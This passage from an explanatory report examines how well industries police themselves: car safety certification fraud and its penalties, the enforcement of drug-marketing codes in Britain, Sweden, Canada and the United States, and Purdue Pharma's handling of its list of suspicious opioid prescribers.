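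Kaiami thought Toyota was not responsible, but Toyota acknowledged in its *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) that the growing number of cars it had asked Daihatsu to develop since 2013 may have been a burden. The rise in irregularities from 2014 fits that explanation but does not prove it. A company that chooses and pays its own investigators may get a narrower account of who is to blame.

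Cheating on a test does not always mean the car is unsafe. Daihatsu repeated tests and technical checks on the affected models, and TÜV Rheinland's Japanese business confirmed the results. Nearly all the models met the legal standards. The main exception was a small car whose doors might not unlock properly after a side collision, and Toyota knew of no related accidents. So much of the saving from cheating was probably the time and money for a second test. The scandal was therefore less serious than Takata's, but Daihatsu could not have known in advance which shortcuts were harmless.

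The transport ministry inspected Daihatsu's headquarters the next day and later ordered the company to reform. Daihatsu's chairman and president resigned. The ministry also told other manufacturers to check their own past applications, and in June 2024 Toyota, Honda, Mazda, Suzuki and Yamaha admitted irregularities. Some of Toyota's tests had used harsher conditions than the rules required, such as a heavier barrier in a rear collision, and Toyota cited this as evidence that the cars were safe. The responses suggest that much of the problem had gone unnoticed because nobody had asked manufacturers to check.

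### The bill arrived late

GM, Takata and Volkswagen all eventually paid heavily. GM's costs included $575 million for civil lawsuits (Juneau Empire, *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal*) and a victims' programme that it expected to cost more than $600 million (CarNewsCafe). Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion (U.S. Department of Justice, *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*). The Los Angeles Times (2017) also gives figures for Volkswagen.

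| Company | Employees knew | Company admitted it | Main American payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 2001–02 (weak switch); 2012 (link to airbags) | 2014 | $900 million to the government, $575 million for lawsuits, over $600 million to victims |
| Takata | About 2000 | 2015–17 | $25 million fine, $850 million to carmakers, $125 million to injured people |
| Volkswagen | 2006 | 2015 | $2.8 billion criminal fine, $1.5 billion in civil penalties, about $15 billion to settle with car owners and regulators |

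The cheap key would clearly have been worth it for GM. Fitting it to all 2.59 million cars would have cost under $2.6 million, and the payments in the table come to about $2.1 billion, or roughly $800 million in 2005 money when discounted over ten years at 10%. The key would therefore have paid for itself if GM had seen even one chance in 300 of this outcome. Nobody at GM seems to have done this sum. Ford's fuel-leak memo at least had a column for deaths, whereas GM's engineers had classed the switch problem as a customer annoyance. Their mistake looks simpler in hindsight than it was, because a carmaker gets thousands of complaints and cannot redesign a part for each one. Although this harm was costly to GM, the usual incentive to prevent such harms cannot work on a company that misjudges them.

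GM's 2009 bankruptcy also wiped out the shareholders who owned the company when it rejected the key change, so the owners who paid in 2015 were largely different people.

Volkswagen's American payments came to about $33,000 for each of the 590,000 diesels, more than many of them had cost new. Almost none of that money went to people who breathed the exhaust. Researchers at MIT and Harvard estimated in 2015 that the extra pollution had caused about 59 early deaths in the United States, but nobody can identify the victims, so no family could sue. Volkswagen paid because it had lied to the government and to its customers, who could prove what they had bought. A carmaker that caused the same pollution without making a false statement would have paid far less.

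Takata could not afford both compensation and a full fine for its fraud. The range under federal sentencing guidelines was $771 million to $1.54 billion, based on the company's $482 million gain from the fraud. Prosecutors therefore settled for $25 million, about 3% of the lower figure. Takata filed for bankruptcy five months after agreeing to plead guilty. Carmakers had to replace tens of millions of inflators and bore much of the cost themselves.

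The people who made the decisions mostly faced lighter penalties than their companies. MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014) reports that GM dismissed 15 employees, including DeGiorgio. Prosecutors charged none of them. American prosecutors indicted three Takata executives and several Volkswagen managers, most of whom stayed outside the United States.

### Most recalls start with the maker

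Scandals are a poor guide to how self-certification usually works. Makers start most American recalls themselves, often over something minor such as a loose bolt or a wrong label, and often before anyone is hurt. NHTSA said that its investigations had influenced 123 of the 803 vehicle recalls in 2014, so makers began about 85% without pressure from an investigation.

That share overstates how much carmakers do unprompted. The 123 recalls that NHTSA influenced covered about 19 million of the 64 million vehicles recalled that year, around 30%, so the agency's pressure mattered more for large recalls. The comparison is approximate because the 19 million included some tyres and child seats. A recall counts as the maker's own if NHTSA has no investigation open, even if the recall comes late. GM's switch recall appears to count, although it came 20 months after GM's engineers had confirmed the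 cause and only after a family's lawyer had found the evidence.

Regulators can also affect recalls they don't request. In 2014, while Congress and prosecutors were examining the switch, GM issued more than 80 recalls covering about 30 million vehicles, some of them well over a decade old. GM had probably become much more willing to call a known problem a defect, since it is unlikely to have discovered all those defects in a single year. In 2015 Congress raised the maximum civil fine for a related series of violations from $35 million to $105 million. This gave every maker a somewhat stronger reason to report early, though the new maximum is still small compared with the cost of a recall like Takata's.

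Some of that pressure eased in 2025. NHTSA lost about a quarter of its staff through buyouts and layoffs, which leaves fewer people to read complaints and question a carmaker's account of a defect. In July, Congress also cut the fine for missing federal fuel-economy standards to zero. The standards remain law, and carmakers must still report their results.

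## Do drug companies obey the marketing codes they wrote?

Drug companies regularly break the marketing codes that their own trade associations write. In Britain, the industry's enforcement body found breaches in 1,139 cases involving 159 companies between 2004 and 2021, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Delayed rulings on drug company marketing code breaches ‘untenable’ for patient health*. Most of those companies broke the code in more than one year. Many of the breaches appeared in medical journals, where any doctor or competitor could read them.

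### Why misleading promotion pays

Once a company has developed a drug, each extra pill usually costs little to make, so a sales message that makes the drug sound safer or more widely useful than the evidence supports can be very profitable. In the earlier inequality, the profit the company would give up by marketing the drug accurately (g) is large, and the chance that anyone traces the harm to the company (p) is usually small. If an elderly patient on an antipsychotic has a stroke, nobody can easily tell whether the drug caused it, let alone whether an advertisement influenced the prescription.

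Promotion changes what doctors prescribe. *Pharmaceutical Industry Off-label Promotion and Self-regulation* (Vilhelmsson, Davis and Mulinari, 2016) cites research in which restrictions on sales visits reduced off-label prescribing of antidepressants and antipsychotics to children. *Complaints about Violations of Voluntary and Pharmaceutical Industry-Run Medicine Promotion Codes* (Lexchin, 2023) cites a systematic review that found no evidence that contact with drug companies improved prescribing, although companies say sales visits keep doctors informed about new treatments. In one study Lexchin describes, doctors in Vancouver and Montreal reported in questionnaires after sales visits that representatives had given no safety information in almost two-thirds of visits and had mentioned unapproved uses in 13%.

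Companies do have a reason to want some rules. A false claim that one drug works better than another takes sales from the second drug's maker, which will want it stopped. But the makers of statins, which lower cholesterol, can all gain if they all exaggerate how many people need one. Lexchin uses this example to argue that industry codes mostly protect companies from each other. If he is right, a code will work best on unfair comparisons and worst on exaggerations that help every company.

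### How the British system handles a complaint

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) wrote its first code in 1958. In 1993 it set up the Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) to enforce the code, which covers claims about drugs, the conduct of sales representatives, and gifts and hospitality for doctors. The law also bans misleading drug advertising, but the state regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), leaves most cases to the industry.

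Zetterqvist, Merlo and Mulinari (2015), in *Complaints, Complainants, and Rulings Regarding Drug Promotion in the United Kingdom*, describe the procedure, which runs as follows:

1. Anyone can complain, and the PMCPA keeps the names of individual complainants confidential. A company with a complaint about a rival must normally try to settle it with the rival first.
2. A panel of PMCPA officials reads what both sides submit and rules separately on each disputed point, or "matter". It does not carry out its own investigation, and the complainant has to show that a breach is more likely than not.
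3. A company that accepts a ruling against it promises to stop the offending activity and pays a charge for each matter. If a company's complaint about a rival fails, the complaining company pays instead.
4. Either side can appeal to a board on which half the members come from the industry. The others include doctors, a pharmacist, a nurse and a patient advocate. Losing an appeal costs extra.
5. In serious cases the PMCPA rules that the company has breached Clause 2, which covers conduct that discredits the industry, and advertises the ruling in the professional press. The appeal board can also order an audit, a public reprimand or a corrective statement.
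6. The ABPI's own board can suspend or expel the company.

ABPI members paid a charge of £2,500 for each matter until 2010 and £3,500 after that. The charge rose to £5,000 in January 2024, according to *Delays in dealing with complaints against drug companies are growing, BMJ finds* (Boytchev, Mulinari and Ozieranski, 2024). The ABPI calls it an administrative charge because it helps to pay for the system. The charges don't cover the full cost, so members also pay an annual levy. A company that breaks the code therefore pays something close to a fee for its own case, and no part of the charge reflects what the company earned.

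### Britain and Sweden compared

Zetterqvist and colleagues chose Britain and Sweden because both industry and regulators had praised the two countries' self-regulation of drug marketing. They counted every complaint and ruling from 2004 to 2012 and found more than one breach of the marketing codes a week in each country.

| | Britain | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints | 933 | 916 |
| Cases in breach | 597 | 536 |
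| Breaches treated as serious | 100 | 101 |
| Complaints from active monitoring | 2 (0.2%) | 430 (47%) |
| Complaints from health professionals | 370 (40%) | 68 (7%) |
| Average charges per year, 2009–12 | €765,000 | €447,000 |
| Charges as a share of drug sales, 2009–12 | 0.0051% | 0.014% |

The British charges, including the cost of any audits, averaged about €701,000 a year over the full nine years, or roughly €10,600 per case in breach. For every €1 million of drugs sold between 2009 and 2012, British companies paid about €51 in charges and Swedish ones about €140. Zetterqvist and colleagues cite an estimate that companies in the United States spent 9% of sales on promotion, or €90,000 per €1 million. A marketing department could treat the charges as a minor expense.

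More than half of the British breaches involved misleading or unsupported information and claims. In one serious case, Takeda advertised its diabetes drug Actos as raising no long-term cardiovascular concerns, without mentioning that it could worsen heart failure or that patients with a history of heart failure should not take it. In another, an Eli Lilly representative implied that a hospital might lose funding for an educational post unless it used more of Lilly's insulin. The company had apparently not approved this.

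Seven companies committed more than ten serious breaches each across the two countries, led by Pfizer with 19 and Bayer with 16. Some continued their breaches after promising to stop. In Sweden, Bayer kept advertising its impotence drug Levitra as fast-acting after three rulings against the claim.

Monitoring differs between the two countries because Swedish companies must send the enforcer copies of their printed advertisements, mailings, internet advertisements and films, while British companies have to do so only if asked. The PMCPA seldom asked, although an agreement with the MHRA had made routine checks part of its job since 2005. In Sweden, monitoring also uncovered 44% of the serious cases. Sweden has less than a sixth of Britain's population but found almost as many breaches. This may be partly because the Swedish code also covers medicines sold without a prescription.

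Even the Swedish checks missed about half of the violations identified in the earlier study of antidepressant advertising, which covered 124 different advertisements. The industry's two enforcement bodies had found 23 violations, and independent reviewers found another 24, Lexchin notes.

Current and former employees made 45 of the complaints in Britain and none in Sweden, possibly because Sweden normally names the complainant. Sweden also had no serious cases about gifts, hospitality or sponsorship, while Britain had several. Checking advertisements cannot uncover hospitality such as a dinner.

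The number of breaches fell in both countries over the period, which could mean companies were behaving better. In Sweden, however, rulings fell by 23% while companies submitted about 41% less material and advertised less in journals. The number of breaches per item submitted therefore seems to have risen by around 30%.

### Repeat offenders and slower rulings

Mulinari, Pashley and Ozieranski (2025), in *Patterns of company misconduct, recidivism, and complaint resolution delays*, extended the British record to 2021 and analysed 1,776 complaints. Of the 159 companies that broke the code, 63 did so in only one year, so for most of them a ruling did not end their problems with the code. Twenty companies broke it in at least half of the 18 years, and ten did so in 14 or more. Those ten were not necessarily the least careful, because large companies with many products tend to face more complaints.

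The PMCPA's Clause 2 rulings, which mark serious breaches, rose from about 11 a year between 2004 and 2018 to 25 in 2019, 30 in 2020 and 23 in 2021, according to the University of Bath. Fierce Pharma's *‘Persistent and severe misconduct’ triggers call for reform* reports that 81 companies received at least one such ruling, and about half of them received one in two or more years.

This rise may partly reflect better reporting. Rival companies and health professionals made most complaints in 2004, but by 2021 most were anonymous. Boytchev and colleagues don't say how many of the anonymous complainants worked for the companies they complained about. If many did, the PMCPA may have begun to hear about conduct that used to stay hidden.

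The PMCPA also became slower. The average case took 11.8 weeks in 2004 and 38.4 weeks in 2021, while the average for cases that went to appeal rose from 20.4 weeks to 43.3. A company can often keep using the material until the panel rules, and the campaign may be over by then, so a delay means the company pays the charge later and keeps more of the profit. The PMCPA's director, Alex Fell, blamed a growing number of complaints, many of which contained several complicated allegations. The ABPI raised its charges partly to clear the backlog, with a target of considering 90% of cases within 90 days by the end of 2024.

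### Canada's two codes

Judging by reported complaints, drug companies seem almost never to break one Canadian marketing code. Innovative Medicines Canada (IMC), the trade association for most of the large companies, enforces rules on sales representatives, meals and sponsored education. It can fine a member C$25,000 for a first breach and C$100,000 for a fourth within a year. Lexchin found that IMC reported six complaints between 2012 and 2018, five of them from competitors, and upheld none. It reported nothing about complaints for the next three years.

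Companies are unlikely to be complying perfectly, given what the Vancouver and Montreal doctors reported about sales visits. The code's vague wording makes a breach hard to prove. For example, meals must be "reasonable", and companies may hand out a "limited quantity" of free samples. IMC relies entirely on complaints to find breaches, and its own members supply most of the committee that judges them. Even the maximum fines for four breaches in a year, a total of C$250,000, would have added only 2% to 12% to what companies spent promoting each of the 50 most heavily promoted drugs in 2016.

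Under the second Canadian code, the Pharmaceutical Advertising Advisory Board (PAAB) checks advertisements before companies use them. Its members include medical, pharmacy, consumer and industry groups. The industry helped to create the PAAB in the mid-1970s after the health minister threatened to regulate. Between 2012 and 2021 the PAAB reported 42 complaints, one without details. Lexchin analysed the other 41 and found that the PAAB had upheld 81 of the 114 allegations in them.

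Only 12 of those complaints involved advertisements that the PAAB had checked in advance, although companies sent it about 79,000 submissions over the decade. Advance checks probably stop many misleading advertisements, which would make them more useful than a small fine afterwards. The evidence is not conclusive, because all 41 complaints came from competitors and health professionals and none from the PAAB's own monitoring. Advance checks also cannot cover what a representative says in a doctor's office.

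### Payments to doctors

The European industry also wrote its own rules for disclosing what companies pay doctors for speaking, advice and travel. *Ethical pharmaceutical promotion and communications worldwide* (Francer, Zamarriego Izquierdo and colleagues, 2014) presents these rules as an example of the industry adopting higher standards that a few companies had introduced first.

The disclosure rules have a large gap because, in Britain and several other countries, data-protection law has let doctors refuse to be named. The company then publishes only a combined total for everyone who refused. A doctor who earns a great deal from one company has more to lose from being named than one who accepted a train ticket, so the missing names may include some of the most important ones. The Canadian code does not require companies to publish individual payments. Since 2013, US federal law has required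 drug companies to report most payments to doctors by name, whether or not the doctor agrees.

### Novo Nordisk's suspension

The ABPI's strongest penalty in recent years was against Novo Nordisk, the Danish company that makes the weight-loss drug Saxenda. The company paid for courses, advertised on LinkedIn, that trained pharmacists and other health professionals to set up weight-loss services. The courses were free and played down Saxenda's side effects. The appeal board found that they were a large promotional campaign "which Novo Nordisk knowingly paid for and which was disguised", according to Fierce Pharma's *Novo Nordisk accepted back into UK pharma group*.

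The Prescription Medicines Code of Practice Authority (PMCPA) investigated Novo Nordisk from June 2021 to November 2022 (The Pharmaceutical Journal, *Novo Nordisk suspended from ABPI membership for two years*). In March 2023, after an audit, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI) suspended the company for two years. Novo Nordisk lost its place on the association's board and in all its other groups, along with its access to briefings (Research Professional News, *Novo Nordisk blocked from pharmaceutical industry group membership for two years*). The ABPI imposed this punishment even though one of the company's senior managers had been its president. Two medical royal colleges also stopped working with the company.

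Novo Nordisk could still sell all its products during the suspension. It launched a stronger weight-loss drug, Wegovy, in Britain in September 2023, six months into the suspension, and the NHS still allowed it to fund obesity clinics. PMCPA (2025) reports that in April 2024 the ABPI board raised serious concerns about the company's culture and asked whether its global management had taken the matter seriously enough. As a global company, Novo Nordisk may not have cared much about one national association's rules.

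Novo Nordisk had to send the ABPI's board a progress report every quarter, and the PMCPA audited the company again in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 the board decided that the company's systems and culture had improved enough, and the ABPI restored its membership. The PMCPA had recorded another breach in 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *Novo Nordisk returns to ABPI fold after two-year suspension*. Outsiders can't judge how much changed because the audits are confidential.

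The ABPI has used this level of sanction only eight times in about 40 years, according to European Pharmaceutical Review. Before Novo Nordisk, the last company to receive it was Astellas, in 2016. Between 2019 and 2023 the PMCPA ruled against Novo Nordisk ten times over Saxenda. One was a Clause 2 ruling in 2020 over material at a fertility conference that did not make clear that women trying to conceive should avoid the drug. The earlier rulings on Saxenda did not prevent the campaign that led to the suspension.

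### The same drug under two systems

Vilhelmsson and colleagues examined all 74 cases from 2003 to 2012 in which the PMCPA found that a company had promoted a drug for an unapproved use, patient group or dose. The cases involved 43 companies, 19 of them more than once. The companies paid about £260,000 in total, or £3,500 per case, which is typically less than the price of one print advertisement. If a drug earned its maker £500 a year per patient (an invented figure), seven extra patients would cover the average charge within a year.

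For six drugs, American whistleblowers had accused companies of promoting the same unapproved use.

| Drug | Unapproved use | British charges | American settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risperdal | Children | £2,500 | $2.2 billion |
| Aranesp | Less frequent, larger doses | £2,500 | $762 million |
| Botox | Headache and others | £7,500 | $600 million |
| Versatis (Lidoderm in the US) | Pain not caused by shingles | £5,000 | $193 million |
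| Seretide (Advair in the US) | Milder lung disease | £2,500 | $25 million |
| Abilify | Psychosis other than schizophrenia | £2,500 | $4 million |

The sums are not directly comparable, because the American market is far larger and some of the settlements covered other uses, other drugs or other kinds of misconduct. The British cases also covered much less conduct. For Risperdal, an antipsychotic, the PMCPA ruled on one advertisement. It showed a woman in a playground walking away from a trail of objects, including a doll and a wedding veil, with text urging doctors to "prescribe early". In the United States, prosecutors alleged a campaign lasting years, in which the company told doctors that they would have to prescribe more Risperdal to keep earning speaking fees.

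Johnson & Johnson, which sells Risperdal, may have behaved better in Britain. The country has one main buyer of drugs and bans advertising prescription medicines to the public, so some American tactics would not work there. Vilhelmsson and colleagues think it more likely that the British system cannot detect that kind of campaign. Competitors made 57% of the off-label complaints, and 97% of the cases aimed at doctors involved printed material. Only two of the 74 cases described what a company told its own staff, compared with 37 of 41 American whistleblower complaints. Both British cases came from anonymous employees. In one, a representative reported that the company had encouraged staff on a conference call to promote a skin cream to plastic surgeons for an unapproved use.

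The comparison cannot show how much hidden promotion there was in Britain, because nobody with the power to demand documents looked for it. The MHRA itself published only nine off-label rulings in the same period, and Vilhelmsson and colleagues found no sign that anyone had referred a case to the MHRA for possible prosecution.

### Prosecution in the United States

The US industry's code has no formal system for judging complaints, partly because of competition law. Instead, the FDA checks advertisements that companies must submit to it, and the Justice Department prosecutes the worst cases, often with evidence from whistleblowers. Between January 2009 and September 2012 the department recovered nearly $10.5 billion from drug companies in such cases, or about 0.8% of prescription drug sales. As a share of sales, that is roughly 150 times what British companies paid in charges.

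The penalties look smaller beside the sales of the drugs involved. Lilly's Zyprexa settlement came to about three and a half months of sales. Warner-Lambert's $430 million for Neurontin was about two months of sales at the 2003 rate of $2.7 billion a year. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion, mainly over the antidepressants Paxil and Wellbutrin, the diabetes drug Avandia and the asthma drug Advair. Sales of the first three alone came to about $28 billion over the years the case covered, according to IMS Health, which tracked drug sales, so the settlement was at most 11% of sales. Only part of those sales came from illegal promotion, so some penalties may still have exceeded the profit from it. But the companies could reasonably have hoped never to pay them.

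Evidence that the prosecutions changed prescribing is also thin. Wang and colleagues found that new off-label prescriptions for Zyprexa stopped falling after its settlement, and Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues concluded in a 2011 study that prosecution had not deterred off-label use of Neurontin. But the American system makes companies' methods public, and without it much less would be known about how they plan off-label campaigns.

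In September 2025 President Trump ordered a crackdown on misleading drug advertising to the public. The FDA announced about 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of warnings to companies, and said it would change the rule that lets television advertisements mention only a drug's main risks and refer viewers elsewhere for the rest. This could make advertisements more accurate, but it does little about sales visits or payments to doctors. Whistleblower cases do address those practices, but in September 2024 a federal judge in Florida ruled that letting private people sue on the government's behalf was unconstitutional. The government appealed. If higher courts agreed with the judge, sales representatives would have much less reason to report misconduct.

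### The industry's defence

The industry argues that codes are quicker and cheaper than courts and cover more than the law does. Francer and colleagues, most of whom worked for trade associations and one for the PMCPA, add that international companies must follow the code even in countries with weak laws or none. They see the code as a shared promise that companies have a reason to keep because the details of breaches are published, and they don't consider fines the main sanction.

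Speed is an advantage of self-regulation. Johnson & Johnson settled the Risperdal case in 2013 over conduct that began in 1999, while the PMCPA took about nine months to rule on a case even in 2021, when it was slow. A quick ruling can stop a misleading advertisement while doctors are still reading it. Publicity is less convincing as a deterrent, because 19 of the 43 companies with off-label rulings offended again. The PMCPA's advertisements about breaches also give few details and attract far less attention than an American criminal case.

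A defender could also say that finding so many breaches shows that the British system works, and this is partly right. Australia's industry body handled three complaints in 2018–19, while Britain's PMCPA received 87 in 2018 and upheld 60. Mulinari and colleagues, among the system's strongest critics, compared 30 European self-regulatory bodies and concluded that Britain's was better than most at identifying possible breaches. Companies in the other countries probably break their codes more often than the records show.

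But we can't tell from a high count what share of breaches the system finds. Companies settle some disputes privately, and the PMCPA closes some minor ones without publishing a report. Sales representatives' conversations with doctors leave little evidence. A change in the number of rulings could therefore reflect a change in misconduct or in detection. Repeated checks on a random sample of advertisements and sales visits would help to distinguish the two, but the PMCPA relies on complaints.

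The MHRA has a legal duty to step in if self-regulation fails. Boytchev and colleagues report that, in reply to a freedom of information request, the agency said it had no set criteria for recognising such a failure and decided case by case.

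## Did opioid companies act on their own lists of suspicious customers?

Opioid companies were fairly good at spotting suspicious customers but much worse at dropping them. Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, kept a list of more than 1,800 doctors and other prescribers it distrusted, but by 2013 it had reported only about 8% of them to the authorities. Wholesalers that supply pharmacies set limits on opioid orders, then raised the limits or shipped far more than the limits allowed. A trade association judges breaches of a marketing code, but each opioid company judged its own customers, and some of the worst were also among the most profitable.

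### The law left the design to the companies

OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid with effects similar to heroin's. In the United States, only people and companies registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) may make, distribute, prescribe or dispense such drugs. *Diversion* is the movement of a drug from this chain into illegal use, for example when a doctor sells prescriptions to people who resell the pills.

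A DEA regulation requires makers and wholesalers to "design and operate a system" that reveals suspicious orders, and to inform the agency when they find one. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent or that depart substantially from the normal pattern. The regulation does not define how large an unusual order is, so each company chose its own limits and warning signs. This is close to what Priest called firm-defined regulation.

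The DEA also limits how much oxycodone companies may make each year. It bases these quotas partly on the companies' own figures for legitimate prescriptions, so a company that leaves out what it knows about bad prescribers can get permission to make more pills.

### Region Zero

In 2001 a congressman told Purdue's executives to use their sales data to "weed out" bad doctors. The following year the company began training its sales representatives to report warning signs at doctors' offices, such as long lines, very young patients, people nodding off in the waiting room and frequent cash payments. The Los Angeles Times' *OxyContin maker closely guards its list of suspect doctors* described the system in 2013. Purdue's lawyers reviewed the reports. Sales representatives had to stop visiting any doctor the lawyers judged too risky, and they no longer earned commission on that doctor's OxyContin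 prescriptions. The lawyers also moved the doctor out of the numbered sales territories into a database called Region Zero.

By Purdue's count, it had received 3,200 reports and told police or medical regulators about 154 prescribers. Robin Abrams, a Purdue lawyer, said the list existed to keep sales staff away from risky doctors and that policing doctors was not the company's job. She said Purdue would report a doctor if, for example, a sales representative saw an apparent drug deal in the car park, but she thought law enforcement "wouldn't be interested" in vaguer suspicions. The head of a Los Angeles County task force on healthcare crime said investigators could use the data. The president of California's medical board told the Los Angeles Times, "We would be thrilled to have that information" (*State senators urge maker of OxyContin to turn over names of physicians*).

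Purdue had some reason to be careful about reporting doctors, because an investigation can ruin an innocent doctor and leave patients without treatment. But a regulator can check a suspicion before acting on it, and Purdue had already found these suspicions strong enough to stop sales visits to the doctors involved.

Purdue's own analyses showed that doctors prescribed more when its staff visited them, so ending visits to a listed doctor was likely to reduce sales. But the doctor could still prescribe OxyContin, and Purdue still collected the money. Only a report to the authorities was likely to end those sales, which prosecutors later put at more than $100 million a year. Total OxyContin sales averaged about $1.6 billion a year between 1996 and 2013. Purdue often stopped visiting listed doctors but rarely took the more expensive step of reporting them.

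### How the list helped Purdue against its rivals

In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush and snort. It then studied 364 active prescribers in Region Zero, its list of suspicious doctors. Their prescriptions for the strongest OxyContin pill, which addicts preferred, fell by 80%, while their prescriptions for Opana, a rival painkiller that people could still crush, rose by about 400%. A fall that large suggests the list was mostly right about these doctors, though a few patients with real pain may have disliked the new pill.

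Purdue gave the study to the FDA as part of its argument that the old pill was too dangerous for generic companies to copy. The FDA agreed on 16 April 2013, the day Purdue's patent was due to expire.

Purdue says it gave the DEA 82 names in April 2011, eight months after the new pill went on sale. If those are among the 154, that one batch makes up more than half the names it had reported since 2002. Abrams said the company had waited until its analysis "showed some scientific validity". Keith Humphreys, a Stanford professor and former White House drug adviser, thought Purdue had kept quiet until reporting gave it a market advantage. The timing fits both explanations. But Purdue treated the list as good evidence when it wanted to keep out generic copies, and its lawyer called each entry "essentially a judgment call" when journalists asked why it had reported so few.

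### What New York found in 2015

New York's attorney general looked at 103 prescribers in the state whom Purdue had put on its no-call list between 2008 and March 2015. Sales representatives had visited about two-thirds of them, more than 1,800 times. Many of these visits probably came before Purdue listed the doctors, so they are better evidence that Purdue was slow to list them than that it ignored the list. Purdue agreed to strengthen the no-call programme and paid $75,000. One New York doctor who appears in the later federal charges brought in about 11 times that amount after a sales representative had reported the practice.

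### What prosecutors alleged

The U.S. Department of Justice's charges in *United States of America v. Purdue Pharma L.P.* cover May 2007 to February 2018. In that time, Purdue reviewed about 6,500 prescribers and pharmacies. In more than a hundred cases, it kept marketing to prescribers despite information that they were diverting drugs. In hundreds of others, it stopped visiting the prescribers but still honoured savings cards that cut what their patients paid for Purdue's opioids. In thousands more, it stopped marketing to the prescriber but told no regulator.

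So even by the prosecutors' account, Purdue followed its no-visit rule much more often than it broke it. The exceptions mattered because the top 2% of opioid prescribers wrote nearly 80% of OxyContin prescriptions. All ten prescribers described in detail in the charges were in the company's "Core" or "Super Core" groups of top prescribers. Prosecutors may have picked them because they prescribed so much, but losing them would also have cost Purdue the most.

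The table shows six of the ten prescribers. Visits and revenue are counted from when, according to prosecutors, Purdue first had good reason to suspect the prescriber, though for the oldest cases the count seems to start only in 2007.

| Prescriber | First warning | What Purdue did | Later visits | Later OxyContin revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1, Nevada | October 2009 | Listed in 2010, resumed visits in 2011 | 371 | $4.9 million |
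| No. 2, New York | November 2014 | Listed in 2017, after an indictment | 34 | $0.8 million |
| No. 3, Alabama | December 2011 | Kept visiting until the doctor gave up his licence in 2013 | 40 | $7 million |
| No. 6, Ohio | February 2004 | Listed in 2009, resumed visits in 2015 | 226 | $47.1 million |
| No. 7, Nevada | September 2003 | Listed in 2013, resumed visits in 2015 | 262 | $10.6 million |
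| No. 10, New York | November 2003 | Listed in 2014, kept visiting colleagues at the clinic | 227 | $25.8 million |

The figures for all ten total about 2,100 visits and $119 million. Purdue listed five of them and later let its sales staff return. According to the charges, Purdue did not refer any of the ten to the DEA or another authority during the periods the charges cover.

In most of these cases the warning system worked, but the people who read the warnings did not act on them. In November 2014 a sales representative reported that Prescriber 2's former partners had disagreed with the quantities the doctor prescribed, and that a pharmacist would no longer fill the prescriptions. The representative did not want to go back, and a senior employee in the programme recommended ending the visits and referring the doctor to the DEA. A colleague questioned making a referral based on "information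 told to us from others", and within hours the group decided to keep visiting. A court convicted the doctor of unlawful distribution in 2018.

Prescriber 3 wrote more OxyContin prescriptions than anyone else in the country between 2010 and 2013. An internal memo from February 2013 noted that he wrote 5,000 to 6,000 opioid prescriptions a month and that the state medical board was reviewing his licence, but recommended that the visits continue. He surrendered his licence the next month.

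Sales managers could also reopen a decision. After Purdue listed Prescriber 7, the local representative and district manager asked every year to resume visits, and in 2015 Purdue agreed after an "expedited" review. Nobody in the process had a comparable reason to ask Purdue to put a doctor back on the list. Some employees knew that the savings cards undermined the policy. One wrote in an email that giving them to listed prescribers was "inconsistent with our reason for not calling on the prescriber", but senior staff still approved some deliveries.

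According to the charges, Purdue executives at various times gave the board data on listed prescribers, including the prescriptions, units and dollars each one generated. In 2011, Purdue staff told the DEA three times that the programme was effective.

### What Purdue admitted

Purdue pleaded guilty to three felonies in November 2020. The facts it agreed to in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020) are narrower than the charges. Purdue admitted that it conspired to defraud the DEA between May 2007 and March 2017. It had failed to report or stop visiting more than a hundred prescribers when it had enough information to know that it should. It also admitted that it did not disclose in its quota reports that Region Zero prescribers had written more than 1.4 million of the OxyContin prescriptions.

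The other two felonies concerned kickbacks. Purdue paid two doctors, partly through speaking fees, to prescribe more of its opioids. It also paid $959,700 to Practice Fusion, a medical-records company, partly to increase its own opioid sales. The contract included on-screen alerts about pain treatment.

The agreed facts cover ten prescribers whom the government had identified to Purdue, presumably the same ten as in the case histories. They do not include the case histories, the estimate of more than $100 million a year or the claim that Purdue kept honouring savings cards for listed doctors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, the civil claims that Purdue settled remain allegations, except where they overlap with its criminal admissions.

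This was the second guilty plea. In May 2007 an affiliated company admitted marketing OxyContin as less addictive than rival painkillers, and it and three executives agreed to pay about $635 million. Prosecutors dated the conduct in the 2020 case from the same month, probably because the first settlement covered what came before, so the date doesn't show that Purdue had stopped and then started again. But the first penalty did not make the company enforce its own list.

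### What Purdue paid

Purdue's 2020 penalties came to $8.3 billion: a $3.544 billion criminal fine, $2 billion in forfeiture and $2.8 billion for civil claims. Purdue was already bankrupt, and the government agreed to collect only $225 million, less than 3%, so that more would go to the states, local governments and tribes that were also suing. The $225 million equals about two years of Purdue's revenue from Region Zero prescribers.

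Purdue's owners, the Sackler family, had taken more than $10 billion out of the company in the decade or so before the bankruptcy, so that money was not available to pay its fine. Roughly half of it went on taxes. Prosecutors charged no owner or employee in the 2020 case. Judge Madeline Cox Arleo, who sentenced the company in April 2026, pointed out that she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, according to the Associated Press' *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve* (2026).

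### The wholesalers' limits

Wholesalers, also called distributors, buy drugs from manufacturers and deliver them to pharmacies. Three of them, McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen, control about 85% of the American supply. Between 2005 and 2016, they shipped more than 900 million doses of oxycodone and hydrocodone, another opioid, to West Virginia, or about 500 for every resident, including children.

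Many wholesalers used *thresholds*, monthly limits on how much of a drug each pharmacy could buy. When an order went over the limit, the wholesaler was supposed to hold it, ask the pharmacy for an explanation and report it to the DEA if the answer was unconvincing. A pharmacy could ask for a higher limit, for example because a cancer clinic had opened nearby.

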